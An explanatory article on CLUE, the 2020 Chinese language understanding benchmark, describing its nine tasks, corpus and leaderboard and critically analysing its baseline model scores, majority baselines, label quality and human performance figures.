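# CLUE: the 2020 benchmark for Chinese language understanding and its nine tasks

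## Why CLUE was built and how its tasks were chosen

CLUE (Chinese Language Understanding Evaluation) is a benchmark for computer models that process written Chinese. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests and scoring rules that researchers use to compare models. Xu, Hu and colleagues presented CLUE in December 2020 at COLING, an international conference on computational linguistics. It has nine tasks and comes with a small diagnostic set written by linguists, a large corpus of raw text, a software toolkit and a public leaderboard.

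The tasks test natural language understanding (NLU), or whether a model understands what a text means. In some, the model sorts texts into categories. In natural language inference (NLI), the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral to it. For example, if someone is wearing a padded coat, they must be wearing at least one piece of clothing, so the first statement entails the second. In machine reading comprehension (MRC), the model answers questions about a passage or fills in blanks in it.

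The team designed CLUE with pre-trained models in mind. These are neural networks that first learn from large amounts of raw text (pre-training) and then train further on the labelled examples of one task (fine-tuning). The standard example in 2020 was Google's BERT, which learns by predicting hidden pieces of text. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, and the original Chinese BERT works character by character, so it can often predict a hidden character from the rest of the same word. Whole word masking removes this shortcut by hiding all the characters of a word together.

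Each task has a training set for fine-tuning, a development set for choosing the model's settings and a test set for the final score. The score is usually accuracy, the share of items that the model answers correctly. When the model has to copy its answer from a passage, CLUE uses exact match (EM), the share of questions for which the extracted answer is identical to a reference answer, so even one extra character makes an answer wrong. Both scores need a baseline for comparison, usually the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. On CLUE's inference task this baseline is 38.1%, so a model that scores 40% has learned almost nothing about the task.

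### The English models and the gap in Chinese

CLUE followed the pattern of *GLUE*, an English benchmark. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built GLUE from nine existing datasets, with tasks on single sentences and pairs of sentences, because researchers already accepted these as interesting and hard. The common procedure was new. A researcher runs a model on the test items, uploads its predictions to a website and gets back a score for each task and the plain average of those scores. For four of the datasets, the correct test answers had never been public. GLUE also had a hand-made diagnostic set for finding which kinds of sentence a model gets wrong. The training sets ranged from 634 to 393,000 examples, and Wang and colleagues expected models that learned each task from scratch to do worse on the small ones. A good average would then suggest general knowledge of the language.

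The best models soon passed non-expert humans on GLUE, so little more than a year after its release, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced *SuperGLUE*, a successor with harder tasks. By then, a single score on a public leaderboard had become the way to show progress.

Researchers working on Chinese had datasets but no shared evaluation procedure. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in the preprint of *CLUE*, report that different groups ran different evaluation pipelines on different datasets, so results often couldn't be compared between papers. Small datasets made comparison even harder, since a minor change in how a group evaluates its model can then shift the results considerably. The models had also been trained on different raw text, most of it in small collections, so a higher score could be due to a model's design or just to its training text.

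### Five criteria

The preprint gives five criteria for choosing tasks. The first is diversity in task type, text length, type of understanding and amount of training data. For example, CLUEWSC2020, in which the model decides whether a pronoun and a noun in a literary sentence refer to the same thing, has 1,244 training examples. ChID, in which the model fills a blank with one of ten idioms, has about 577,000.

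Tasks also had to be well defined and easy to process, and the team prepared the data so that users could concentrate on their models. AFQMC, for example, consists of pairs of customer questions to the payment company Ant Financial, and the model determines whether the two questions in each pair mean the same thing.

The third criterion is that tasks be "challenging but solvable", which excluded those that were too simple or that models had already solved. The team's example is multiple-choice reading comprehension, which CLUE includes as C3, a set of questions from exams for language learners. The fourth criterion is that tasks be representative and useful in practice. IFLYTEK, in which models sort descriptions of phone apps into 119 categories, resembles work that app stores do.

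Finally, tasks should "ideally" measure how models handle features particular to Chinese. ChID does this directly by asking models to fill blanks with fixed idioms, usually four characters long, which Chinese writers use frequently and whose meaning often differs from the literal meaning of their parts. It is the only one of the nine tasks built around such a feature. CLUEWSC2020 and C3 follow the format of English datasets, and the inference task follows a collection method used for English. Most of CLUE is Chinese because of its text rather than its task design, which is one reason the later dispute over translated data mattered to the design, though it in effect concerned only one task.

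The remaining four tasks are TNEWS (sorting news headlines into 15 categories), CSL (judging whether a list of keywords belongs to a scientific abstract), CMRC 2018 (finding the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage) and OCNLI (natural language inference).

The published paper presents CLUE as an open-ended, community-driven project. The team called for tasks, did not accept every proposal, and ended with seven existing datasets and two new ones. The new ones appear to be CLUEWSC2020, for which linguists annotated sentences from 36 contemporary literary works, and CSL, for which the team generated false keywords and mixed them with real ones. The other seven each came from a competition, an earlier collection or a paper of their own.

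### A task list that kept changing

The project began under the name ChineseGLUE. Li reported on the technology site Synced on 30 October 2019 that a group of researchers and enthusiasts, including graduates of Tsinghua, Peking and Zhejiang universities, had launched it. It had nine datasets then, as the published benchmark does, but only TNEWS and CMRC 2018 are in both. The original nine were LCQMC and BQ for matching questions, XNLI for inference, TNEWS and THUCNEWS for classifying short and long news texts, INEWS for sentiment, MSRANER for recognising names, and CMRC 2018 and DRCD for reading comprehension in simplified and traditional characters.

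By March 2020 the leaderboard had six classification tasks, according to Xu, Zhang and Dong (2020) in *CLUECorpus2020*. An early copy of the project's repository page, CLUEbenchmark's *CLUE benchmark*, from about that spring, lists six: AFQMC, TNEWS, IFLYTEK, CLUEWSC2020, CSL and CMNLI, an inference set translated from English. A second table covers reading comprehension, with CMRC 2018, ChID and C3. The page still offers DRCD as a dataset, but it counts towards neither table's average.

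The preprint followed in April with eight tasks, none of them inference. In it, the team used CMNLI only to train the models it ran on the diagnostic set. The change seems to have been made late, because the introduction still lists inference among the tasks. A later passage also describes nine tasks, three each for single sentences, sentence pairs and reading, although the table has only two sentence-pair tasks.

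OCNLI (Original Chinese Natural Language Inference) filled this gap in October 2020. Its repository, CLUEbenchmark's *OCNLI* (2020), stresses that the dataset was made without human or machine translation. With OCNLI as the ninth task, Xu and colleagues could describe the published benchmark as "all on original Chinese text", which would not have been true if it had included CMNLI.

Many developers get CLUE from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. The copy there still includes CMNLI, although CMNLI is not one of the nine tasks in the COLING paper that the copy cites.

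"CLUE score" can therefore mean several different averages. The scores of BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two standard sizes, show how much these averages differ. All these figures are from 2020.

| Where the average appears | Tasks in the average | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| CLUECorpus2020 paper, March | AFQMC, TNEWS, IFLYTEK, CMNLI | 67.57 |
| Repository, classification | the same four, CLUEWSC2020, CSL | 68.77 |
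| Repository, reading | CMRC 2018, ChID, C3 | 72.71 |
| Preprint, April | AFQMC, TNEWS, IFLYTEK, CLUEWSC2020, CSL, CMRC 2018, ChID, C3 | 68.83 |
| Published paper, December | the preprint's eight and OCNLI | 69.20 |

An average over "the nine CLUE tasks" is ambiguous, because the two tables in the repository also cover nine tasks but include CMNLI instead of OCNLI. BERT-base scored 79.69 on CMNLI and 72.2 on OCNLI, so swapping one for the other changes its nine-task average by about 0.8 points, which is more than the gap between some models in the 2020 tables. Scores for a single task can also differ between sources. For CMRC 2018, the repository gives BERT-base an exact match of 71.60, while the preprint gives 69.72. Anyone comparing two CLUE scores should first check which tasks each one includes, and preferably compare task by task.

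### The pre-training corpus

Models had been pre-trained on different text, so the team released a shared corpus of 214 GB in three parts. If everyone pre-trains on the same text, differences in scores better reflect the design of the models. The Chinese Wikipedia, at about 1.1 GB, was too small for this.

The 14 GB CLUECorpus2020-small is the most varied. More than half of it is news, with 2.5 million articles from roughly 63,000 sources. The rest is the Chinese Wikipedia, customer comments from Dianping and Amazon, and 4.1 million questions and answers from sites such as Zhihu (only answers with at least three upvotes).

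CLUECorpus2020 proper contains 100 GB of text from Common Crawl, an organisation that archives large parts of the web every month and gives the archives away. Xu and colleagues took the crawls from July to December 2019 and filtered them with simple rules. They kept Chinese sentences, cut each text back to its last closing punctuation mark, and removed sentences with words from a list of obscenities. They also removed lines that mentioned JavaScript and sentences with a curly bracket, which is common in code and rare in prose. When the same four consecutive sentences appeared more than once, they kept one copy.

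The third part, CLUEOSCAR, is another 100 GB, which the team filtered from the 250 GB of Chinese text in OSCAR, a multilingual corpus. OSCAR is extracted from Common Crawl, so the two large parts may well overlap. The preprint gives the size of the whole corpus as about 76 billion "Chinese words", but these are almost certainly characters, because the CLUECorpus2020 paper reports 35 billion characters in its 100 GB, nearly the same number per gigabyte.

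To test the quality of their corpus, Xu, Zhang and Dong pre-trained BERT-base once on 1 GB of it and once on 1 GB of Wikipedia, with the same settings and 125,000 training steps each time. The average over four tasks was only slightly higher with the new corpus (64.99) than with Wikipedia (64.47), and the Wikipedia model did slightly better on AFQMC. The experiment suggests that filtered web text is about as useful as the same amount of Wikipedia text, and far more of it is available. In a further comparison, using 3 GB of text instead of 1 GB raised the average by about a quarter of a point, with 375,000 steps for both models.

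The benchmark's own baselines were trained on different text, so they were not compared on equal terms. Of the nine models in the preprint's results, the authors name only ALBERT-tiny and RoBERTa-large as trained on the CLUE corpus. The others were trained on whatever text their developers had used.

### The toolkit and the leaderboard

PyCLUE is a Python package for fine-tuning common pre-trained models on CLUE tasks and writing their predictions in the format the leaderboard accepts. According to its page, CLUEbenchmark's *PyCLUE* (2019), the first version came out on 5 December 2019 and a rewritten one on 10 May 2020. The rewritten version handled AFQMC, TNEWS, IFLYTEK, CMNLI and the diagnostic set. Support for reading comprehension was planned for August to October 2020, and users had to run those tasks with separate scripts in the main repository.

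The leaderboard works like GLUE's. Users upload predictions for the test sets, and the system returns a score for each task. The average in the papers is again unweighted, so CLUEWSC2020, with 290 test items, counts as much as ChID, with 23,000. The team marks a result as "certified" if the model is open-source and the team can reproduce its score. Companies could also enter private models without the mark, but outsiders could then examine only the uploaded predictions. OCNLI also has its own leaderboard, where entrants submit two sets of predictions, one from a model fine-tuned on all of the roughly 50,000 training pairs and one from a model fine-tuned on only 30,000 of them.

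## How the nine tasks work

CLUE has three single-text tasks, three text-pair tasks and three reading comprehension tasks, and the table lists them in that order. Most of the exact sizes come from the copies of the data on Hugging Face and in the catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

| Task | Source of the text | Input | Output | Training / development / test | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
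| TNEWS | Toutiao news | a headline | one of 15 categories | 53,360 / 10,000 / 10,000 | accuracy |
| IFLYTEK | app descriptions | a description | one of 119 categories | 12,133 / 2,599 / 2,600 | accuracy |
| CLUEWSC2020 | 36 literary works | a text with a marked noun and pronoun | same thing or not | 1,244 / 304 / 290 | accuracy |
| AFQMC | Ant Financial customer service | two questions | same meaning or not | 34,334 / 4,316 / 3,861 | accuracy |
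| CSL | Chinese academic journals | an abstract and some keywords | all keywords real or not | 20,000 / 3,000 / 3,000 | accuracy |
| OCNLI | news, fiction, government reports, TV, phone calls | two sentences | entailment, contradiction or neutral | about 50,000 / 3,000 / 3,000 | accuracy |
| CMRC 2018 | Chinese Wikipedia | a passage and a question | a stretch of the passage | about 10,000 / 3,400 / 4,900 | exact match |
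| ChID | news, novels, essays | passages with blanks and ten idioms | an idiom for each blank | about 577,000 / 23,000 / 23,000 blanks | accuracy |
| C3 | exams for learners of Chinese | a text, a question and two to four answers | one of the answers | 11,869 / 3,816 / 3,892 questions | accuracy |

### Headlines and app descriptions

TNEWS consists of 73,360 headlines that the Chinese news platform Toutiao published before May 2018. One headline is a question about whether the reader would play the game Miniworld if Minecraft disappeared, and its correct category is games. Many headlines are harder to categorize. Xu and colleagues point out that a headline can belong under both finance and technology, for example. The dataset gives each headline only one correct label, so a model that picks the other suitable category gets no credit.

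IFLYTEK, which comes from a 2019 competition run by the technology company of the same name, has longer texts and many more categories. There are 119, including food, car rental and education, so several often suit the same app. In one published example, the description calls "Heroes of Steel" a role-playing game, but the correct category is strategy.

CLUE lists IFLYTEK as "long text classification", but the team's models read only the first 128 tokens of each description (in Chinese, roughly 128 characters) because the team found that most of the useful information was at the beginning. With this limit, the task is a weak test of how well a model handles long texts.

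### The filter on TNEWS and IFLYTEK

For both tasks, the team removed items that a weak model could already handle. They used four-fold cross-validation:

1. Divide the dataset into four parts.
2. Fine-tune ALBERT-tiny, a model about a twentieth the size of BERT-base, on three of the parts.
3. Run it on the fourth part and remove the items that it finds easy.
4. Repeat this with each of the other parts in turn, so that ALBERT-tiny never judges an item it trained on.

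In IFLYTEK, the team first dropped seven of the original 126 categories because they had fewer than ten examples each. In TNEWS, they shuffled the headlines that remained after filtering, then split them into training, development and test sets, so the filter affected the test set too. The paper does not define "easy", but presumably an item counted as easy if ALBERT-tiny labelled it correctly.

The filter makes the tasks harder because most of the remaining items need more than an obvious keyword. But ALBERT-tiny also fails on items with wrong labels, so the filter keeps these along with the really difficult ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 headlines have the wrong label and the filter removes 500 headlines. A model that has learned the task at all will rarely predict the same wrong label, so nearly all of the 50 remain, and their share of the data rises from 5% to about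 10%. Ambiguous headlines also tend to remain, because ALBERT-tiny will often predict the other suitable category.

Human annotators also found these two tasks unusually hard. Xu and colleagues think the large number of categories may explain this, but bad labels would have the same effect. It is therefore unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the language and how much from the labels.

The filter also puts ALBERT-tiny at a disadvantage against the other models, because the team removed the items it was good at. A model's accuracy on either task probably understates how well it would sort everyday headlines or app descriptions, which include easy items.

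### Pronouns in literary sentences

CLUEWSC2020 is a Chinese version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, an English test that requires some knowledge of the world to work out what a pronoun refers to. The Chinese version has 1,838 noun-pronoun pairs. In one item, a narrator says that an open wound was full of dirt, with gravel and splinters in it, and that he carefully picked "them" out. The model has to decide whether "them" refers to the wound. The correct answer is no, because people pick gravel and splinters out of wounds.

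The team does not report how many of the answers are "yes" and how many are "no", but the 2020 results strongly suggest an uneven split. BERT-base, ERNIE-base and ALBERT-tiny differ greatly in size or training, yet all three scored about 63.4%, which is 184 of the 290 test items. The most likely explanation is that about 63% of the test items have the same label and the models gave it almost every time. If so, the majority baseline is about 63%, and a score in the low sixties shows no skill at resolving pronouns. The test set is also so small that one item changes the score by about a third of a percentage point.

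### Customer questions

AFQMC comes from a developer competition held by Ant Financial. Most of the questions are about Huabei and Jiebei, the company's consumer credit and loan services. The questions are informally worded and full of typing errors, with asterisks in place of numbers.

A model can't rely on shared words here. For example, one customer asks how often Jiebei carries out an assessment and another asks how long the assessment takes. The questions look much alike in Chinese, but the correct label is "different".

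Some labels are harder to defend. One customer has activated Huabei and asks why it doesn't work on the shopping site Taobao, and another asks why Huabei can't be used on Taobao. The pair is again labeled "different". The first customer gives one more detail, but another annotator could easily have called this a match.

Of the first 100 training pairs on Hugging Face, only 28 are labeled "same", so a model that always answered "different" would get 72 right. These pairs are not a random sample, but they suggest a majority baseline of around 70%. ALBERT-tiny scored 69.92% on the test set, so it may have learned almost nothing about matching questions.

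### Real and false keywords

For CSL, the team collected abstracts from Chinese journals in the natural and social sciences, along with the keywords each article's authors chose. In some lists, they replaced one real keyword with a false one, which the model has to detect.

The false keywords come from the abstract itself. To find convincing ones, the team used tf-idf, a standard measure of how characteristic a term is of a document. Its usual form is:

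tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / df(t))

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times term t occurs in document d, N is the number of documents in the collection, and df(t) is the number of documents containing t. Suppose a technical term occurs four times in an abstract and appears in 100 of 20,000 abstracts. With natural logarithms, its score is 4 × log(200), or about 21. If a general word like "method" also occurs four times but appears in half of the abstracts, its score is only 4 × log(2), or about 2.8.

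An author might well have chosen a high-scoring term as a keyword, which makes the task hard and is also its main weakness. One abstract in the dataset is about the traces that electronic data leave in computer systems and how auditors can use them. The keywords listed for it are "computer audit", "data trace" and "log file". One of these is false, but all three would be reasonable keywords. To some extent, the model has to guess which of several good terms the authors picked.

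### Writing an inference dataset in Chinese

OCNLI uses the method of MNLI, a large English inference dataset also part of GLUE. Annotators receive a sentence (the premise) and write new sentences (hypotheses) that must be true, might be true or cannot be true if the premise is true. In their paper on OCNLI, Hai Hu and colleagues report hiring 145 students from Chinese universities, all native Chinese speakers studying Chinese or another language.

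People who write hypotheses soon fall into habits, such as adding "not" to the premise to get a contradiction. For most of the dataset, the team therefore asked for three hypotheses of each kind, expecting the second and third to be less obvious. In one part they paid a bonus for variety, and in another they allowed a negative word in only one of the three contradictions. One resulting pair has the premise "it's Saturday today", from a phone call, and the contradiction "yesterday was Sunday". Recognizing the conflict requires knowing the order of the days.

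Four more annotators then labelled about 15% of the pairs, and the majority label among the five, counting the writer's own, became the correct one. At least three of the five agreed on more than 98% of these pairs. The whole development and test sets went through this check, but most of the training set did not.

The precautions only partly worked. The team fine-tuned models on OCNLI with every premise replaced by the same meaningless word, leaving only the hypotheses to learn from. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, still reached 65.0% on the test set, far above the 38.1% from always choosing the most common label. Some of this accuracy comes from words that hint at the label. Of 472 hypotheses containing the word for "any", 439 are contradictions, and "at least" usually signals entailment. Where the team limited negative words, writers turned to "only", which became a new clue to contradiction.

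The training and test sets also share many premises. The smaller training set on the OCNLI leaderboard therefore leaves out every pair whose premise also appears in the development or test set. Models trained on it scored 1.5 to 2.5 points lower, which the team attributes mainly to having less data.

### Original or translated text

CMNLI, the inference task that OCNLI replaced in the published benchmark, has about 392,000 training pairs, nearly eight times as many as OCNLI. They are MNLI's training pairs translated into Chinese. According to an early version of the project's page, copied in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, the team made CMNLI's development and test sets by combining those of MNLI and XNLI, a version of the same task in 15 languages.

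Translation is a cheap way to get this much data, but it introduces mistakes. The first training pair on Hugging Face is about "cream skimming", the business practice of serving only the most profitable customers. In the first sentence, the Chinese term for "skimming" means reading a text quickly. The second sentence has a different, equally odd translation of the phrase, so a model has to treat two nonsensical terms as equivalent.

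The OCNLI team argues that even correct translations cause problems. Translated sentences keep English features that are unusual in Chinese, such as long relative clauses, and they are about Western people and places. In XNLI's Chinese development set, which human translators produced, 11.6% of the examples contain more than ten Roman letters. The labels are also less reliable, because annotators assigned them to the English sentences. When five Chinese students relabelled 200 of these pairs, their majority answer matched the official label 67% of the time, compared with 84% for 200 OCNLI pairs.

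The team also compared the two kinds of text as training data, using XNLI's machine-translated training set. RoBERTa scored 78.2% on OCNLI's test set after training on OCNLI, but only 70.4% after training on the much larger XNLI. Training on both gave 75.6%, so adding the translated pairs lowered the score. CMNLI gave results similar to XNLI's.

This comparison favours OCNLI because its training and test pairs come from the same sources and the same group of writers. CLUE's diagnostic set, which other linguists wrote, is a fairer test. On that set, the model trained on OCNLI scored 61.3%, the model trained on XNLI scored 62.5%, and the model trained on both scored 63.7%. The first two were about level, even though OCNLI supplied only about 25,000 training pairs and XNLI supplied 392,000. The evidence for testing models on original Chinese is therefore strong, but translated text still seems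 useful for training, at least in large amounts.

### Finding answers in Wikipedia

*A Span-Extraction Dataset for Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules for the annotators who wrote the questions in CMRC 2018. They skipped passages in classical Chinese or with too much jargon, wrote at most five questions per passage, and avoided repeating the passage's wording so that models could not just search for matching phrases. Each development and test question has three reference answers, because two more people marked answers without seeing the first one.

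The scoring is the weak point, because exact match treats a partly correct answer the same as a wrong one. One question asks where the game developer Firefly Studios has its headquarters, and the reference answer is "London, UK and Canton, Connecticut". A model that answers "London, UK" scores zero.

Cui and colleagues also report F1, which gives partial credit for the characters the two answers share in the same order. In Chinese, "London, UK" has four characters and the full reference answer has twelve. All four are correct, so precision is 1, but they cover only a third of the reference answer, so recall is 1/3. F1 combines the two as 2 × (1 × 1/3) / (1 + 1/3), which is 0.5.

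CLUE leaves out F1, although it can be far from the exact-match score. In the original paper, BERT-base had an exact match of 67.8% and an F1 of 86.0%, so many of its wrong answers were at least partly right. Human annotators also sometimes disagreed about where an answer should end. On a question about why a character in a Sherlock Holmes story was behaving strangely, some included the words "so she did not dare to tell the truth" and others left them out.

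### Choosing idioms

*ChID* (Zheng, Huang and Sun, 2019) takes passages from news, novels and essays and replaces their idioms with blanks. In one passage, everyone is afraid to show themselves except one woman, who stands on her balcony watching soldiers go by. The correct option means roughly "to keep to oneself". The others include "to disappear from the scene" and "to live alone, away from the crowd", as well as some that make no sense here, such as "to proceed without a hitch".

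The difficulty depends mostly on these wrong options. Zheng and colleagues measured how similar idioms are by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent how words are used. They excluded any idiom whose similarity to the correct one was above 0.7, because it might be a synonym and therefore also correct. They took three wrong options from the ten most similar remaining idioms and chose three more at random, which made seven options including the correct answer. CLUE has ten options, also with a mixture of similar and random idioms.

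The cut-off doesn't remove every idiom that would fit. In the passage about the soldiers, many readers might accept "to disappear from the scene", but only the idiom in the original text counts as correct. *Chengyu-Bench* (2025), a newer test of Chinese idioms, argues more broadly that filling blanks cannot fully show whether a model knows when an idiom is appropriate.

Published sizes for ChID vary widely because some are given in passages, some in blanks, and some in groups of passages. The original dataset has 580,807 passages but 728,713 blanks, since about a fifth of the passages have more than one. CLUE's version is smaller, with 498,611 passages and 623,377 blanks, and its task table gives sizes in blanks. Hugging Face lists 84,709 training items because each item there combines several passages that share one list of ten idioms. In the sample item on that page, seven blanks have seven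 different answers from the same list. If this is typical, a model that fills the blanks together can rule out idioms it has already used, which makes the task easier than if each blank had its own ten options.

### Exam questions

C3 has 19,577 questions on 13,369 short texts from two language exams, HSK and MHK. About half of the questions are about dialogues. In one dialogue, a man says they should be able to read the subtitles from the seventh row, and a woman reminds him to set their phones to vibrate. The question is where they are, and the answer is a cinema, though neither of them uses that word.

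Most of the questions need this kind of inference. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2019) analysed 600 of them in *Investigating Prior Knowledge for Challenging Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension* and found that 86.8% required knowledge from outside the text. For 57.3%, this included general knowledge of how the world works. The answer matched the text almost word for word in only 13.2%.

Random guessing gives 27.2%, as most questions have four options. A simple rule that looks for options whose words appear close together in the text reaches 43.1%, so surface clues help somewhat. To see when they mislead, Sun and colleagues scored each wrong option w by how much more it resembles the text d than the correct option c does:

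plausibility(w) = S(w, d) − S(c, d)

S is 1 if an option appears word for word in the text and 0 if the two have no characters in common. When even the most plausible wrong option scored below −0.8, all three models tested answered at least 90% of the questions correctly. When it scored above 0, all three did worse than their own average. The models evidently still tended to choose answers that repeated the words of the text.

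The texts average only 117 characters, so C3 does not test whether a model can follow a long document. The exams were also freely available online when Sun and colleagues collected them, so a model pre-trained on large amounts of web text may have seen some of the questions along with their answers.

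## What the models and the human annotators scored

For the published paper, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned nine pre-trained models on the nine tasks. The simplest is BERT-base, a 12-layer model that Google trained on the Chinese Wikipedia. In the other models' names, "wwm" stands for whole word masking and "ext" for extended training data. RoBERTa keeps BERT's design but changes the training method, and ALBERT saves memory by using the same parameters in every layer. ERNIE-base adds information from knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts. XLNet-mid uses a different pre-training method and divides text into different units.

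### How the team ran the models

A pre-trained model turns a text into lists of numbers, so the team added an output layer that converts these into an answer. For classification, the layer picks a category. When a task has two texts, the input contains both, with a separator between them. For CMRC 2018, the added layers predict where the answer starts and ends in the passage. For ChID and C3, the model processes each option together with the passage and scores it, and the option with the highest score is the answer.

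The team fine-tuned each model separately for each task, with three runs per task, and reported the test score of the run that did best on the development set. The results therefore don't show how much the runs differed, and the differences can be large on a small task.

In the preprint by Xu and colleagues, the models' maximum input length was 512 tokens for C3 but only 64 for ChID, so they chose idioms for longer ChID passages without the full context.

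### The 2020 results

The average is unweighted, and bold marks the best model in each row.

| Task | RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large | ALBERT-xxlarge | RoBERTa-wwm-ext-base | RoBERTa-large | BERT-wwm-ext-base | ERNIE-base | BERT-base | XLNet-mid | ALBERT-tiny | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | **74.90** | 72.49 | 71.17 | 71.01 | 70.27 | 69.72 | 69.20 | 68.58 | 56.01 | 85.09 |
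| TNEWS | 58.61 | **59.46** | 56.94 | 57.86 | 56.84 | 58.33 | 56.58 | 56.24 | 53.35 | 71.00 |
| IFLYTEK | **62.98** | 62.89 | 60.31 | 62.55 | 59.43 | 58.96 | 60.29 | 57.85 | 48.71 | 66.00 |
| CLUEWSC2020 | **81.38** | 61.54 | 72.07 | 62.44 | 62.41 | 63.44 | 63.45 | 61.04 | 63.38 | 98.00 |
| AFQMC | **76.55** | 75.60 | 74.04 | 74.02 | 74.07 | 73.83 | 73.70 | 70.50 | 69.92 | 81.00 |
| CSL | 82.13 | **83.63** | 81.00 | 81.36 | 80.63 | 79.10 | 80.36 | 81.26 | 74.56 | 84.00 |
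| OCNLI | **78.20** | 77.70 | 74.72 | 76.82 | 74.42 | 74.11 | 72.20 | 72.63 | 65.12 | 90.30 |
| CMRC 2018 (exact match) | **76.58** | 75.15 | 73.89 | 76.11 | 73.23 | 73.32 | 69.72 | 66.51 | 53.68 | 92.40 |
| ChID | **85.37** | 83.15 | 83.62 | 84.50 | 82.90 | 82.28 | 82.04 | 83.47 | 43.53 | 87.10 |
| C3 | 72.32 | **73.28** | 63.90 | 63.44 | 68.50 | 64.10 | 64.50 | 67.68 | 31.86 | 96.00 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that models did better if they were larger, had more pre-training data or used whole word masking. The evidence is strongest for size. RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large beat the smaller RoBERTa-wwm-ext-base on all nine tasks, by an average of 3.73 points. However, the two models also differed in training, as the large one trained from scratch for two million steps and the smaller one started from BERT and trained for one million.

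The effects of data and masking are harder to separate. BERT-wwm-ext-base has the same design as BERT-base and scored 1.07 points higher, mostly because of gains on C3, CMRC 2018 and OCNLI. But it was trained with both whole word masking and about 5 billion more tokens, so either could be the reason. More data also didn't always lead to a higher average. The preprint lists 15 billion tokens for ERNIE-base and 5.4 billion for BERT-wwm-ext-base, yet ERNIE-base scored lower.

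XLNet-mid did poorly on CMRC 2018, and the team links this to SentencePiece, the method the model uses to divide text into units. SentencePiece can join several Chinese characters into one unit, and a model can't exactly mark an answer that begins or ends inside a unit.

The scores in the CLUEbenchmark repository fit this explanation. XLNet-mid was 4.65 points behind BERT-base on exact match but only 1.99 points behind on F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers. It seems to have found roughly the right place more often than its exact-match score suggests. But XLNet-mid also differs from BERT in its pre-training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of SentencePiece.

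### How one small task changed the ranking

On CLUEWSC2020, seven of the nine models scored between 61% and 64%, close to the likely majority baseline of 63%. Only the two RoBERTa-wwm-ext models did clearly better.

*FewCLUE* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2021), a later benchmark from the same project, lists a majority baseline of 50% for its version of the task. Nearly all the baselines in that list are 100 divided by the number of possible answers, such as 6.7% for the 15 categories of TNEWS. The 50% is probably not based on a count of the labels either, so it may not contradict this estimate of the baseline.

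This small task accounts for 2.20 of the 2.41 points by which RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large leads ALBERT-xxlarge overall. Without it, the two models would average 74.09 and 73.86.

ALBERT-xxlarge's score of 61.54% is also odd because it is impossible with 290 items, where 178 correct answers give 61.38% and 179 give 61.72%. It matches 88 correct answers out of 143. The repository lists the same score for this model, and its scores for three other ALBERT models also fit a test set of 143 items, so the paper may have kept a result from an earlier, smaller test set. A few other scores on this task are off by a few hundredths of a point, which rounding or typing errors could explain.

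Other models' scores on CLUEWSC2020 changed a lot between the repository and the paper, even though the listed fine-tuning settings are the same. RoBERTa-large fell from 72.7% to 62.44%, while RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large rose from 74.6% to 81.38%. A difference of a few points on this task is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, whether the changes came from the test set or the fine-tuning runs.

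### ALBERT-tiny and its training settings

Xu and colleagues included ALBERT-tiny to see how much accuracy a very small model loses. It scored almost as high as BERT-base on CLUEWSC2020, but about 12 points lower on IFLYTEK and 38.5 points lower on ChID. They conclude that small models have the most trouble with tasks that require a broader understanding of the text, such as reading comprehension.

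The CLUEWSC2020 result is weak evidence that a small model can match a larger one, because BERT-base had apparently not learned the task either. ALBERT-tiny's 65.12% on OCNLI is also less impressive than it looks, because RoBERTa scored about the same when given only the hypotheses.

On C3, by contrast, the published score probably makes ALBERT-tiny look too weak. The model scored 31.86%, not far above the 27.2% expected from random guessing and well below the 43.1% of a simple word-matching rule. Xu and colleagues think its small size is the likely cause. But the repository lists 50.26% for the same model, trained with a learning rate of 0.00005 instead of 0.00002 and a batch size of 32 instead of 24. The learning rate controls how much the model changes at each training step, and the batch size is the number of examples used per step.

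Using the repository's score would raise ALBERT-tiny's average by about 2 points (18.40 / 9), to 58.05. The model would still be last by more than ten points, and 14 points behind BERT-base on C3. Small models seem to struggle with reading comprehension, but much of the original gap on C3 came from the training settings.

The repository also lists higher scores than the paper for some of the stronger models. RoBERTa-large, for example, scored 67.55% on C3 in the repository and 63.44% in the paper. According to the preprint, this model was pre-trained on sequences of 256 tokens, half the usual length, which may have lowered its scores on long inputs.

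### How the team measured human performance

Four of the human scores come from the papers that introduced OCNLI, CMRC 2018, ChID and C3. For the other five tasks, the CLUE team used three annotators. In the preprint, annotators who had seen only the instructions and a few examples did not do very well, so the team trained them before the test. Each annotator labelled 30 to 50 development items, checked them against the correct labels and discussed mistakes with the others. They then labelled 100 random test items, and the human score is the accuracy of their majority vote.

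The CLUEbenchmark paper on OCNLI describes a similar procedure with more people and items. Five undergraduates practised on 20 examples with explanations, then labelled 300 test pairs. For two pairs, no label had a majority, so the team counted the answer as "neutral", the most common label in the test set.

The individual annotators on the five tasks often disagreed considerably:

| Task | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Mean | Majority vote |
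|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNEWS | 57 | 66 | 73 | 65.3 | 71 |
| IFLYTEK | 54 | 80 | 50 | 61.3 | 66 |
| CLUEWSC2020 | 94 | 97 | 95 | 95.3 | 98 |
| AFQMC | 83 | 81 | 76 | 80.0 | 81 |
| CSL | 93 | 80 | 67 | 80.0 | 84 |

On CSL, one annotator scored well above every model and another scored below all of them. Xu and colleagues point out that the abstracts are full of technical terms, so unfamiliar jargon may have made the task hard. RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large beat the annotators' mean score on CSL and IFLYTEK, but not their majority vote. If the team had used the mean on all five tasks, the human average would have been about 83.1 instead of 85.09.

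The human scores measure how often people agree with a dataset's labels, which may not reflect how well they understand the text. During fine-tuning, a model trains on thousands of labelled examples and can learn the labelling conventions, such as when to label two similar questions in AFQMC as different. The annotators had at most 50 examples to learn from.

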